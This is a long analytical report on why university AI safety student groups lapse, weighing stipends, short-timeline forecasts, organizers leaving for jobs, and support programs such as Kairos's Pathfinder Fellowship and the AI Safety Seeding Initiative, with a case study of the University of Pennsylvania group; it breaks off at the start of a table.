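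The later survey results partly contradicted Banerjee. Organizers reported working more hours because of stipends, so his own experience was not typical, or at least not universal. His view of how stipends look to others held up better. Organizers often said that other students viewed the stipends mildly to moderately negatively, or that they themselves avoided mentioning the stipends for fear of that reaction. This could affect a group's survival if it deters members who would otherwise become its next leaders, but nobody seems to have measured that.

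Bergal and Zabel had expected AI safety groups to have less trouble here than EA groups, because people associate AI with well-paid technology jobs and an AI safety club doesn't claim to be the best possible use of money. They may have been right, but Open Philanthropy ended undergraduate stipends for both kinds of group.

Open Philanthropy's announcement also raises the worry that generous pay may attract people who care less about the group's purpose and are more likely to leave abruptly for a better offer. A stipend could then fill a vacancy this year but make another more likely next year. Open Philanthropy hoped to screen out such applicants, but this is difficult when much of an organizer's work consists of conversations that no funder sees.

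### Depending on one salary

A group that relies on one employee can lose either the employee or the money. The employee is easier to replace, because the post still exists and anyone can apply for it. But CEA found that hiring for its campus centers took about six months, so a group whose director resigned in May might have no replacement until November, after the autumn recruitment.

Losing the money is worse, and short grants make it fairly likely. Suppose a funder has an 80% chance of renewing a one-year grant each time. The chance that the salary survives the three renewals needed to reach a fourth year is then about 51%. A volunteer group doesn't face this risk. If students in a funded group have left the work to the employee, the group may also have nobody who knows how to do it when the salary ends.

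This danger is plausible, but none of the accounts of paid organizing above describes a group that stopped because a salary ended or a salaried organizer left. The closest is a warning from the only organizer of one university EA group, who commented on CEA's 2024 notice. The organizer called a part-time grant from Open Philanthropy the most important factor in making it possible to set up the group, and feared that some groups would disappear without such grants. The comment doesn't cover what later happened to the group.

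It is unclear whether the University of Pennsylvania's AI safety group, which had lapsed by 2026, ever had paid organizers. Open Philanthropy lists the university among the places where it supported organizers, but the list doesn't show whether the money went to that group or to an EA group, and the students who restarted the AI safety group don't mention pay. Oxford's history counts against the view that groups need paid organizers, because its group kept going for about a year with no employee.

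What a paid employee does probably determines how much a group depends on the salary. If CBAI closed, the Harvard and MIT groups would lose their workshops and perhaps their offices, but they would still have student boards that know how to recruit members and run a course. The organizer who set up a group alone on a part-time grant had no such board.

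## The view that organizers should leave for safety work when they can

A paid organizer can still get a better offer. Some people in the field think the organizer should take it if it is for direct work on AI safety, even if the group suffers. Student groups exist to get people working on AI safety, and the organizer is one of those people, so on this view it can be acceptable for the group to lapse.

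Abby Hoskin had already raised this idea in June 2022, in a comment on *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (2022). Hoskin asked whether those who worry about short timelines should be trying to move people out of "meta work", meaning recruiting and supporting others.

### The argument from short timelines

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* explains the reasoning most fully, but it doesn't tell organizers to quit. Its author collected most of the ideas in January 2025 at a three-day organizers' workshop in Berkeley, California.

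The argument is that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do 99% of today's fully remote jobs, because AI systems will then do the research themselves (if humans still control them). Students who become good researchers after that will be too late to help. On this view, groups should give priority to graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two or three years.

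The post then observes that the most valuable careers to come out of AI safety groups have often been those of the organizers. If a group's main contribution is developing its own leaders, time they spend booking rooms detracts from it. The post concludes that nobody should give up valuable full-time research to do more organizing. It advises researchers to choose group activities that help their own work, such as a reading group for papers they wanted to read anyway. It advises other organizers to consider seriously whether they could become useful researchers within two or three years and, if so, to use the group to get there.

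The post gives no figures for the claim about organizers' careers. The claim is plausible because organizers are usually a group's keenest members, but keen people might have done equally well without organizing. If running a group does help, that is also a reason to keep groups open, since a group that lapses stops training leaders. A group that finds a new leader every year also trains more of them than a group whose leader stays for three years.

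One commenter objected to the preference for graduate students, writing that people with little experience of AI safety have often produced some of the best work, and that undergraduates will often look more promising over a two-year period. This is encouraging for student groups, which find undergraduates easier to recruit. But it also means an undergraduate who leads a group may be ready for direct work before graduating.

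### What the forecasters said then and say now

The deadline came from forecasts that are now almost two years old. The post cites Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, who in November 2023 gave a median estimate of 13 years until AI could do 99% of remote jobs. By January 2025, Cotra thought progress on tasks that take experts several hours was almost twice as fast as expected.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, expected the change much sooner. The post lists his probabilities as 19% for 2025, 19% for 2026 and 12% for 2027, or 50% in total by the end of 2027. A student who joined a group in January 2025 and needed two years of training therefore had a 38% chance of being too late, and one who needed three years had a 50% chance. Kokotajlo also put 24% on the change coming after 2035 or never. His forecast alarmed many organizers, but it is a poor reason to let a group close, because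 even students who needed three years had a 50% chance of finishing in time.

The change did not happen in 2025. Removing that year from Kokotajlo's distribution and altering nothing else moves the midpoint from the end of 2027 to 2029.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now focus on a narrower milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

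The group's next update, later in 2026, moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. AI Futures Project estimated that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its earlier scenario of rapid progress. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. One of the three forecasters was more cautious, giving a 60% chance that it would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All these figures assume that only technical difficulty slows development, so government restrictions on AI would make the dates later. Safety research could also need people for some time after AI takes over the coding.

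Cotra, who now works at METR, separately forecast in January 2026 a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research and development by the end of that year, and a 5% chance of an AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that the forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

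Organizers therefore have good reason to take short timelines seriously, but the forecast dates move by a year or two within a few months. A student might have left university in early 2025 because Kokotajlo's median was 2027. By the end of that year, Kokotajlo did not expect even the automated coder until late 2029, and the student's decision to leave would have been far harder to undo than the forecast was to revise.

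### Whether organizing is a good use of a student's time

A commenter on the short-timelines post went further than the post, suggesting that organizers consider putting their own careers first if they could have a direct effect sooner than through other people. The commenter had started an AI safety club in college and regretted much of the time it took, because they could have used it to build skills and experience for direct work. They thought their direct work had done significantly more good than their recruiting.

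The regret is useful evidence because founders usually write about their clubs to encourage others. But it comes from one person, who went on to a career in direct work and may know much more about the results of that work than about what became of the club's members. The founder also doesn't say in the comment whether the club survived. If it did, some of its benefits may still be to come.

Yixiong Hao, a co-director of the Georgia Tech group, reached the opposite conclusion about himself. He told Georgia Tech in 2026 that he could do little to affect AI risk directly in the next three to five years, "and that's why I run this group." He thought he could achieve more by persuading other capable people to work on the problem.

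These two organizers don't necessarily disagree. The commenter had good direct work to do, and Hao thought he didn't, at least for a few years. But a student's options can change quickly, particularly if running a group introduces them to researchers and employers. A second-year student may take charge of a group because nothing better is available, get a job offer before the year ends, and leave the group to take it.

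### Why the same post wants groups to survive

Despite its advice to protect research time, the short-timelines post gives six reasons for not letting a group die. Capable new students arrive every year, and timelines could be longer than the organizers think. An organizer can limit the group to activities that take little time from more important work. The group could be useful for future advocacy and could matter for students' wellbeing. Finally, finding a successor is much easier than reviving a dead group.

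The post doesn't measure that difference, which is probably large. A departing leader can introduce a successor to the members, the speakers and the faculty advisor in an afternoon. A student who arrives two years later has to find out who these people were, may not be able to open the group's email, and may have to write a new course. But this comparison assumes that somebody is willing to take over now. If nobody is, the leader has to choose between staying and leaving the group to a future student they don't know.

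If human research will stop mattering within a year or two, new students and longer timelines give little reason to keep a group going, but advocacy and wellbeing still do. The post predicts that students will become more distressed as AI advances, and suggests that emotional support could become a group's most important function. It recommends social events unrelated to AI and time in meetings for people to say how they are. A group can do these things even if its first-year students don't have time to become researchers.

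Advocacy is harder to count on. Groups have helped persuade professors to sign the Center for AI Safety's public statement on AI risk, but according to the post, Open Philanthropy's funding terms prohibited political and lobbying activities. A group that continued for the sake of political work might have had to give up its main source of money before doing any.

### Students who leave university

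In their account of 2024–25 at Georgia Tech, Yixiong and Parv say the group changed its plans partly because of short timelines. They thought a good first-year undergraduate needed at least two years to gain the technical skills for an industry job, while most graduate students only had to redirect their research. The group decided to do more for graduate students, spend less time training new undergraduates and advertise to them less.

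This makes sense if the aim is to produce researchers quickly, but it could leave the group short of future leaders. Yixiong and Parv themselves point out that a first-year student who becomes an organizer can help for several years. Most master's students leave within two years. The loss may be small, though, because the Georgia Tech group still wanted to bring many first-year students into its introductory course and hoped that a good reputation would attract undergraduates without much advertising.

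An organizer at the University of Chicago argued in reply for planning further ahead. The organizer wrote that the students most serious about making a difference under short timelines tend to drop out of college, as three at Chicago had done. For those who remain, the organizer thought it made sense to plan for a world in which AI takes five years or more to transform the economy and research. The Chicago group gives very inexperienced students their first research project, which the organizer thought could save them about a year, but the students would still need at least three years to reach an organization that does good research.

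The organizer admitted to bias and suspected that they kept finding arguments for long-term planning because they thought short timelines much less likely than most other organizers did. The three departures also don't show that everyone who stays expects slow progress. Students may stay because they need a visa, their parents are paying, or nobody has offered them a job.

Still, the advice is sound for a group's leaders whatever their own forecasts, because any plan for next year's course has to rely on the people who will be there to run it. The Georgia Tech organizers mostly questioned the value of first research projects. More than 95% of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with them had some previous exposure to technical research, and the organizers preferred to help the strongest students publish work on AI safety.

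It is unclear from the Chicago comment whether any of the three students who left had run the group. A student in Atlanta who was deciding whether to leave in 2026 had been organizing, and *Arguments for and against me dropping out* describes the decision in unusual detail. The student had just finished the first year of a degree. They estimated that they had put about 65% of their full academic effort into the first semester and about 40% into the second, when organizing and AI safety began to take priority over coursework. For the autumn they expected closer to 15%, the equivalent of taking one class.

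The student therefore compared dropping out with staying enrolled and mostly ignoring classes, which they considered a more realistic alternative than being a full-time student. Their reasons for leaving were short timelines, more time for projects, doubts about the quality of the teaching, and their distance from Berkeley and Washington, where much of the field meets. Their reasons for staying were their immaturity, their existing responsibilities, and the possibility that they hadn't learned enough to contribute for long. They called their own belief in short timelines "pretty unprincipled" and planned to decide by the end of the autumn semester.

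A first-year organizer is the successor Azevedo's calendar requires, but the Atlanta student might have left before the third year began. However, a student who stays enrolled while doing very little coursework could have more time for a group than any other volunteer.

Other people's advice on dropping out usually depends on whether the student already has somewhere to go. One person who replied to *Dropping out isn't a plan* favored leaving for an alignment organization that wants to hire the student, but was more doubtful about leaving if the student isn't yet employable. Someone replying to *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development* would strongly discourage almost anyone from leaving without an excellent alternative. They added that degrees may become more valuable as AI improves, because employers will find it harder to tell applicants apart using test tasks. A commenter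 on the Atlanta student's post suggested, as a compromise, switching to an easier subject that would take about 15 hours a week.

If students follow this advice, the ones who leave will mostly be those with job offers, many of whom are probably organizers. Kairos doesn't say how many of its participants have dropped out of university, or how many of the dropouts led groups.

### Kairos's estimate of how fast people move

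When Kairos started, it estimated that its most promising participants needed one to three years to have an impact. It worried that this was too slow and considered redirecting much of its work away from supporting students. Kairos (2026) now estimates around five to nine months and attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency.

The estimate covers only people Kairos had identified as among the most promising, and Kairos says it is hard to be precise about who they were. They might be the top 10% of participants in SPAR, its program that matches participants with research mentors, and the top 30% in Pathfinder. Pathfinder now takes more than 100 organizers a semester, so the estimate could apply to about 30 of them each time.

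Kairos mentions "different lines of evidence" but publishes no list of participants, no dates and no definition of impact. If its staff judged people promising partly because they were moving fast, the short time would result from how they chose people. The applicant pool has also grown, with SPAR's applications rising from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. The top tenth of a larger pool may include more people who were nearly ready for a job when they applied.

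The fastest participants in a young program are also the first to show results. Suppose half the promising people take six months to start useful work and the other half take three years. A year after they join, only the faster half will have started. Kairos had existed for only about two years, so it could not have seen anyone take three years. It says many more people are moving fast than when its staff began this work. That may well be true, but the size of the change is very uncertain.

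Kairos has better evidence that people do move into safety work. It used an AI agent to search for former participants with full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations, checked each one by hand, and found around 80. That count covers all of its programs, and Kairos doesn't say how many of the 80 had run a student group or how long they took to find their jobs. The figure appeared in an announcement of $50 million in new funding, where an organization wants to show results.

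### Faster results and shorter terms

If the estimate is even roughly right, it strengthens the case for keeping groups open. Suppose human safety research will matter for another two and a half years, and an organizer puts off direct work for a year to run a group. A recruit who needs two years to become useful would contribute only six months of work. To make up for the organizer's lost year, the group would have to find two such recruits at the start of the year, neither of whom would have entered the field otherwise. If recruits need only seven months, one of them would contribute 23 months, nearly twice what the organizer gave up.

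This calculation assumes that the recruit's work is as valuable as the organizer's, which may overstate the group's value. It also assumes that the group would stop if the organizer left. If a capable successor is ready, most of the recruits will still come, and little is lost when the organizer leaves. Organizers who most want to leave therefore benefit most from preparing a successor.

Kairos took the new, shorter estimate of how long students need to move into safety work as a reason to put more into groups. But the estimate applies to organizers too. Under the old estimate, a student could run a group for a year or two while learning the skills for direct work, so they gave up little by staying. By the new estimate, a promising organizer who enters Pathfinder in September could be doing useful safety work between February and June. That leaves much less than the 12 to 18 months that Azevedo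 recommends for finding and preparing a successor.

If every leader left after seven months, which is the extreme case, a group would need about seven leaders in four years, compared with two if each stayed for two years. Few groups can be close to this, because most organizers fall outside the subset that Kairos describes, and organizers can have an impact without leaving, as some students do research while they run a group. But a group whose best leaders did leave this quickly would have to look for the next one almost continuously.

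Demand for organizers' skills has also grown. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest shortage had shifted from researchers to generalists, people who can start and run projects. Someone who has built a student group from nothing fits that description. Later that year, Kairos was hiring for ten roles. It offered a base salary of $105,000 to $145,000 for generalist posts, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, but offered undergraduates no stipend for running a group.

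Kairos supports student groups and also helps their leaders move on. It runs short workshops that it considers the best way to get people who already know about AI safety to switch to it full-time. It is also testing Talent Commons, a database that organizations in the field can use to find promising people from one another's programs. Both projects are meant to get people into safety work, so placing an organizer in a job counts as a success, though it leaves a vacancy in the organizer's group.

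A group can survive such departures, as the groups at Georgia Tech and Oxford did after losing leaders to safety organizations. Up-to-date records help when a leader leaves at short notice, and according to the short-timelines post, people should be able to find these records without asking the current leaders. Interested students should also be able to find out for themselves how to apply for a leadership role.

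## The view that outside help can sustain or restart groups

When a leader leaves at short notice and no member can take over, someone off campus may still be able to find a replacement. People who hold this view think many universities without an AI safety group already have a student who could lead one. That student may not know support exists, may find the job daunting, or may never have considered it. An outside organization could find and train such a student even years after an earlier group lapsed, which would make a lapse much less serious.

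### From a CEA pilot to Pathfinder

CEA ran its Organizer Support Program for EA groups, but AI safety organizers wanted similar help, so in the 2023–24 academic year CEA tried pairing them with experienced mentors too. CEA thought the trial had largely met its goals but that AI safety groups needed more specialized support. These groups had copied most of their methods from EA groups, and some of those methods suited them less well. A separate organization could also reach organizers with no connection to EA.

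CEA hired Agustín Covarrubias in February 2024 to set up this organization. He and a co-founder, Neav Topaz, left at the start of August to form Kairos, the CEA Groups Team reported in *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up to?* (2024).

Kairos took over the mentoring under the name Fieldbuilder Support Program. Over three weeks or more, an experienced organizer helped a newer one write a plan for the coming semester, and the two could keep meeting until the semester ended. The program gave advice but no money, so organizers had to apply separately to Open Philanthropy for their expenses. In July 2025, Kairos took over the funding too and combined it with the mentoring in the Pathfinder Fellowship.

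### What a Pathfinder organizer receives

Pathfinder accepts students anywhere in the world who help lead an AI safety group or plan to found one, according to Kairos's *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*. A student who wants to restart a lapsed group can therefore apply before the group has any members.

Each organizer gets a mentor, who has usually run a university group for at least a year. The autumn 2025 terms in Kairos's *Apply as a Mentor* were three weekly one-hour calls, then monthly or "bimonthly" meetings. Kairos paid the mentor $100 for the first three calls and $300 for continuing through the semester. With monthly calls until December, the two would talk for about six hours in total. That is a small fraction of the time it takes to run even one course, so a mentor can improve an organizer's decisions but does little of the work of running the group.

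In 2025, Kairos gave each group $500 to start, then longer-term funding based on a budget the organizer drafted with the mentor's help. The money pays for things like speakers, computing and pizza. Groups without a legal entity spend it through a capped card from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that handles their finances. Kairos chose this arrangement to simplify taxes and track spending. It probably also makes handovers easier, since the group's money is no longer in a graduating student's bank account.

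Pathfinder also holds workshops on how to advertise, involve graduate students and lead discussions, and gives organizers access to a library of dozens of articles on running a group. The library would be especially useful after a group lapses, because a new founder can learn how to run a fellowship even if nobody on campus remembers the last one. General guides will not include local details, however, such as which professor used to lend the group a room.

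In *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, Kairos recommends that each of a group's main organizers submit a separate application. If one leaves in October, another may already have a mentor. Kairos also asks applicants for an email address they are likely to keep after graduating, which could let it put a later founder in touch with an earlier one.

### The program's growth

Kairos said in 2026 that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. The 15 may date from the CEA pilot, since the CEA Groups Team reported that Kairos accepted 35 organizers from 31 groups in its first round as an independent organization. In autumn 2025 the program had 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos's *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale*. It has roughly tripled in the two years since the first independent round.

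The number of organizers has grown faster than the number of groups because more groups now send two or three people. At the autumn 2025 ratio, 100 organizers would come from a little under 80 universities.

Kairos also gives a figure for the whole network of AI safety groups, including those outside the current round. In autumn 2025 it said the network had grown from a few dozen groups to nearly 100. A year later, its job advertisement *Head of Groups* still gave the figure as nearly 100. Kairos may have reused the earlier sentence, or new groups may only have replaced ones that lapsed. Kairos publishes no list of closures that would show which explanation is right.

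### The AI Safety Seeding Initiative

Pathfinder can't help a university where nobody applies. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (2026), Chin and Rodskog argue that very few students apply because they first have to learn about AI safety without a local group, discover that support exists, and be willing to take on the work and the public role, usually alone. They think this is why only 37 of the top 100 US universities have a group, and they count about 200,000 students at top-30 universities without one.

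The two of them, who had each founded a group, launched the AI Safety Seeding Initiative on July 16, 2026, with funding from Kairos. It works in four steps:

1. The team searches for possible founders on LinkedIn, Reddit, Discord and similar sites, and asks its contacts for names. It welcomes unlikely suggestions. It also wants to hear from students with no interest in AI safety, who can post a notice on a campus mailing list or introduce the team to others.
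2. A candidate has a 20-minute call that requires no preparation. The team judges whether the candidate shares its aims, knows enough about AI safety, takes initiative and has the time.
3. Suitable candidates get help finding co-founders, building a website, planning the group's first months and applying to Pathfinder, which then provides the mentor and the money.
4. For especially promising groups, the team is prepared to go on advising through the autumn, or to lend an organizer who does some of the work. This could be a member of the team or a volunteer from another university's group.

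Looking for co-founders probably does the most to help a group survive, because one-person groups are so fragile. Lending organizers to a new group directly eases the shortage of time, which Chin and Rodskog consider one of the two main burdens of founding a group. But a volunteer from another university has their own group to help run in the same weeks of autumn. And if the volunteer does the difficult parts, the new group's students may not learn to do them before the volunteer leaves.

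The count of 37 doesn't distinguish universities that never had a group from those whose group lapsed. The University of Pennsylvania is one of the initiative's 36 priority universities, although it had an active AI safety group until late 2024. If many of the other 62 universities without a group also used to have one, finding founders will give them groups only until those founders graduate.

The first round left students very little time. Pathfinder's deadline for autumn 2026 was July 28, so a student who answered the announcement immediately had twelve days to pass the call, look for co-founders, make a plan and apply. A student who came forward in August was too late. Kairos also offers grants without mentoring, but newcomers must complete Pathfinder first except in unusual circumstances.

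Neither Kairos nor the initiative seems to have published a count of groups launched in autumn 2026. One known result is that the students restarting Pennsylvania's group thanked the initiative for pushing them to begin. Given the short notice, a low total for the first autumn would be weak evidence against the idea.

### Whether the founders are there to find

Chin and Rodskog's "central bet" is that capable founders already exist at universities without groups. The evidence from earlier attempts is thin and mixed. In 2021 CEA was mostly helping students who already ran groups, but a commenter noted that an EA group at Georgetown had developed after only 15 people signed up for an online introductory course. One person tried to find founders for EA groups at Drexel, Haverford, Bryn Mawr and Swarthmore, all in or near Philadelphia, and failed at all four.

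Tzu Kit Chan, who advises the Seeding Initiative, has seeded or mentored more than 50 university groups. That is much more experience than anyone else in these accounts reports, and it suggests that this work is at least possible on a large scale. But the total combines groups Chan helped start with groups that already existed, and Chin and Rodskog don't say how many are still running.

It is reasonable to worry that a student who needs persuading to found a group may also be quicker to give it up. However, Jeyapragasan also took over Stanford's EA group with encouragement from someone else, McKinnon. McKinnon was on campus and had months to provide it, whereas the Seeding Initiative starts with a short call to a stranger.

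### Regional organizers and residencies

Kairos wants to give groups more than funding and a mentor. It plans to pay regional organizers who would each serve several groups, and to set up residencies where organizers learn from and support other groups. It also wants to help start more groups at top universities and support more student-run events.

A regional organizer could help with problems that a mentor can't solve in a monthly call. Someone who visits the same five campuses every term would know the second-year students and the current leader, and might notice in February that nobody intends to take over. If the leader left, the organizer would still have the contacts and could run a few sessions while looking for a successor. Kairos has not described the job in detail, so this is only how it might work.

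In September 2026, Kairos was still "weighing" regional organizers and residencies, according to its *Head of Groups* advertisement, and the new head would decide which to pursue. Kairos hoped that person would start in October or early November, after most groups had finished their autumn recruitment, so new regional staff were unlikely to affect many groups before 2027.

For the expansion, Kairos has $9.5 million to support groups over two years, or about $95,000 per group if divided equally among nearly 100 groups. A lack of staff attention may be a larger risk than a lack of money. One commenter on Kairos's announcement feared that the organization was spreading itself thin across many new projects and overestimating how clear the measures of success were. Kairos had grown from three staff in January 2026 to twelve when it made the announcement, and it was also starting an incubator,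 a talent database and a special projects team.

### What mentoring can do about succession

Kairos reports how many organizers take part, which doesn't show whether their groups survive. An organizer can attend every call in the autumn and graduate in May with nobody to take over, and the group will still count toward that year's total. It would be more useful to know how many of the 31 groups in Kairos's first independent round were running a course two years later.

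Testimonials have the same limitation. Kairos chose which ones to publish, and organizers whose groups closed are unlikely to be among them. The most relevant comes from João, an organizer at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil, who believes the group would not exist without the program. João is well placed to know why the group began, but the quotation doesn't show whether it continued under another leader.

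Mentors can help with succession if they raise it early. Azevedo wrote a succession template that covers the problems that might arise when organizers leave, and a mentor could go through it with a new leader in September. But Kairos and its predecessor built the mentoring around a one-semester plan, while Azevedo recommends taking 12 to 18 months to find and prepare a successor. Unless the mentor and leader keep working together for three semesters, the mentoring may end before a successor is ready.

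Kairos's separate treatment of new and experienced organizers may make this worse. Organizers who no longer need mentoring can apply for money alone. That is sensible for running events, but these organizers are probably closer to graduation than the new ones, so some may lose regular contact with a mentor just when they should be choosing a successor.

Even a persistent mentor can't make a member want to lead the group. If a group's eight regular members all prefer research, the mentor can suggest splitting up the leader's duties or asking people outside the group, as Turker eventually did with the vegan club. After that, the group needs a new recruit or somebody from elsewhere to run it.

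### The EA groups that CEA revived

The best evidence that outside help can revive groups comes from CEA's pilot universities. In July 2024 CEA began giving extra support to 15 organizers from EA groups at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. Mentoring started in July instead of late August, each organizer had a dedicated mentor, and CEA held a planning retreat in Boston before term. The goals for 2026–27 included having at least 50 students finish each group's introductory fellowship and having a documented handover process, which helps groups survive.

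In *CEA is growing again* (2026), Li, McCurdy and colleagues report that CEA revived several groups at these universities in 2025, including Stanford's. They give figures for the pilot groups and for the larger number of groups that received CEA's ordinary support:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship graduates, pilot groups | 113 | 235 |
| Fellowship graduates, ordinary support | about 650 | about 700 |
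| Highly engaged members, pilot groups | 36 | 84 |
| Highly engaged members, ordinary support | about 200 | about 275 |

The pilot groups grew much faster, as one would expect if intensive help works. But CEA added groups to both programs during the year, so some of the increase comes from counting more groups. If there were still ten pilot groups in 2025, they averaged about 24 fellowship graduates each, around half the goal. CEA also chose some of the world's most selective universities, where good organizers may be easier to find, and several of the groups started from a low point.

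It is also unclear what "reviving" meant, because Li and colleagues don't describe how inactive the groups had been or who led the revivals. Stanford was already among the ten groups with organizers in the program in 2024, so CEA may have rebuilt a weak group that already had a leader. That is easier than restarting a lapsed group, which requires finding a leader first.

Stanford's longer history is less encouraging. Its EA group had already collapsed and recovered once, and CEA used the 2020 group as a model of success when it planned the pilot. By 2025 the group needed reviving again, despite having had committed leaders, salaries and outside support at various times. The outside support was irregular, because CEA stopped its intensive work with leading universities in 2022 and resumed it only in 2024.

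### Restarting a group compared with keeping one going

CEA doesn't publish the cost of each revival, but Kairos's pay rates allow a rough estimate of the cost of preventing a lapse. Mentoring a group for both semesters costs $800 a year at the 2025 rates. If mentoring reduced a group's chance of lapsing in a year from 25% to 20%, Kairos would prevent one lapse a year for every 20 groups it mentored, at a cost of $16,000. If the chance fell only to 24%, preventing one lapse would cost $80,000.

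For restarts, suppose Kairos pays someone $125,000, the middle of its basic range for generalists, to spend a year finding founders. The salary cost per group would be $12,500 if ten groups result, or $25,000 if five do. On these invented success rates, restarting groups costs about the same as mentoring existing ones. Which costs less depends mostly on how much mentoring reduces lapses, which nobody has measured.

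Sustaining a group avoids the gap that comes with letting it lapse and restarting it later. If a course takes 20 students a year and the group restarts two years after lapsing, 40 students miss the chance to take it. Restarting also costs more if the new groups don't last. If half of them stop within a year, the salary cost of each surviving group doubles, to between $25,000 and $50,000.

Restarting is still the only option at a university where the group has lapsed, and it occasionally has advantages. A new founder can drop activities that had stopped attracting anyone and recruit a team from several year groups.

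## Groups that lapsed, and how common this is

Two students set out to restart the University of Pennsylvania's AI safety group in August 2026. The group had kept a public log of its work, so its last two years are better documented than those of most lapsed groups, but the reason it stopped is not in the log or the students' announcement.

### The University of Pennsylvania

Judging by its log, SafeAI@Penn was more like a small research lab than a discussion club. It posted ten updates between February 2023 and December 2024. Five were about conferences accepting members' papers, most recently NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, in September 2024. Two more were about a paper on representation engineering, a method of reading and adjusting what happens inside an AI model. OpenAI cited the paper when it offered grants for safety research, and programmers added a technique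 from it to llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models.

The group also hosted talks by Jan Kirchner, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, in April 2024 and by Leonard Tang, co-founder of the AI testing company Haize Labs, on November 22. Its last update, on December 30, was that a sophomore organizer had joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as a member of technical staff.

In November 2025 the group's page on the university's club site, Penn Clubs' *Safe AI @ Penn*, still advertised weekly discussions of research papers. It listed the group's size as 20 to 50 but showed no registered members, and some edits were waiting for approval from the student affairs office. The page for SafeAI@Penn's *Penn AI Newsletter* also stayed online. The group announced its restart 19 months after the last update. If the group did nothing in between, it missed three semesters, including the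 autumn 2025 recruitment.

The last thing the group recorded was an organizer taking a job at xAI, which may well have contributed to the group stopping. But a group of 20 or more people doesn't have to stop when one second-year student leaves, and other organizers could have graduated in May 2025 or lost interest. The person who posted the news was either the organizer who was leaving or another one, who could have carried on.

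The Penn case is only limited evidence that preparing successors determines whether a group survives, because it is unknown whether anyone looked for a successor. The group did have an organizer in a lower year, as the usual advice recommends, and on a four-year course that student could have stayed until 2027.

The Penn case fits the view about jobs somewhat better. But people who think organizers should leave when they can have direct work in mind. xAI builds AI models, and the update doesn't say that the job there involved safety. Penn may therefore show that AI jobs in general draw organizers away, which would happen even if no safety organization were hiring.

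Lack of interest on campus probably doesn't explain why the group stayed closed so long. *Help re-start AI safety at UPenn* describes an AI major, an AI center and an annual month of AI events. It also mentions that ASSET, a university research center on trustworthy AI, ran an AI safety reading group in the summer of 2026, before the student group restarted, mostly for people who weren't undergraduates. The post was written to recruit organizers, so it may make Penn sound more promising than it is, and interest may have been lower in early 2025.

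Penn is better evidence that outside help works, at least for restarting a group. The Seeding Initiative and people the two students met at EA conferences urged them to begin, and they already had two mentors and a place in Pathfinder when they announced the restart. Whether the help will also keep the group going won't be clear until other students have to take over.

### Penn's effective altruism group

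One of the two students, Hazem, had already revived Penn's EA group as a first-year engineering student. According to Hazem, that group had been inactive since spring 2024, so it stopped some months before the AI safety group did. When Hazem announced the revival, the EA group had two organizers, two advisers and about ten other interested members. It had held three social events and recovered its website, logins and club page. By August 2026 it was active again.

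The two groups may have stopped for the same reason. Many AI safety groups share members with the EA group on their campus, so the loss of a few active people could have weakened both. This is a guess, because there is no public list of who ran either group in 2024.

Hazem's account is hard to reconcile with CEA's. Pennsylvania was one of CEA's pilot universities from July 2024, but according to Hazem the group was already inactive then and remained inactive for at least another year. CEA may have supported an organizer who never got the group going, or Hazem, who arrived in 2025, may not have heard about some of the group's activities. Either way, the extra support doesn't seem to have produced a group that new students could easily find.

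The revival seems to have started on campus. The group had already held its socials when Hazem described it as only "starting to pursue external support", from CEA, for example. This suggests that an energetic first-year can sometimes manage the early steps without much outside help.

Penn's two groups now depend heavily on the same student, Hazem. The EA group asked new organizers for 4 to 10 hours a week, so organizing for both groups at that rate would take 8 to 20 hours. If Hazem took a job or fell behind with coursework, each group would lose one of the two organizers it had when it announced its restart.

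### Other groups recorded as inactive

By a rough count, the directory *In-person AI safety communities* lists 80 university groups. In March 2026 it marked five of them inactive: those at Uppsala, Waterloo, Würzburg, Rotterdam and Cambridge (the renamed Cambridge Long View Initiative). Cambridge students still have the AI Safety Hub, which the directory rates very active, so a university can lose one group and still have another.

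Of the five entries, only Uppsala's gives a reason: the original organizer no longer had "spare bandwidth". This looks like a one-person group that never found a second person, which fits the view about successors. It also fits the view about pay if the organizer was still a student and needed the hours for paid work, but one line in a directory isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Five inactive groups out of 80 is about 6%, but that is probably too low. The directory rated only two American university groups "semi-active", at Penn and the University of Southern California. Both universities appear on Chin and Rodskog's July 2026 list of places without a group, so "semi-active" may often mean that a group has stopped but nobody has confirmed it. Counting all four semi-active university groups as inactive raises the share to about 11%.

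Neither percentage is an annual rate. Some of the inactive groups may have stopped years ago, and the directory may have dropped others. Comparing a saved copy of the March 2026 directory with the March 2027 version would show how many of the 80 groups had stopped within a year.

### What became of the groups of 2022

A list from the past is more useful, because it includes groups that nobody would think to mention today. In mid-2022, one person tried to list every university group with significant AI safety activities, such as a course of several weeks. The list gives the total as 16, although it names groups at 17 institutions. By that November, the number of such groups had risen to about 30.

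Most of the groups on the list were EA groups that ran an AI safety course alongside other activities. Nearly all the AI safety groups at these universities in 2026 have different names, and it is often unclear whether the EA group's organizers set up the new group or someone else started it later. The table therefore uses "new name" for any university with an active group in 2026 and no known gap. "Restarted" applies only to Virginia, where Chin founded the Virginia AI Security Initiative (VAISI) after the earlier EA group had stopped.

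| Institution | Group in 2022 | Group in 2026 | Status | Source for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | OxAI Safety Hub | Oxford AI Safety Initiative | New name | Directory |
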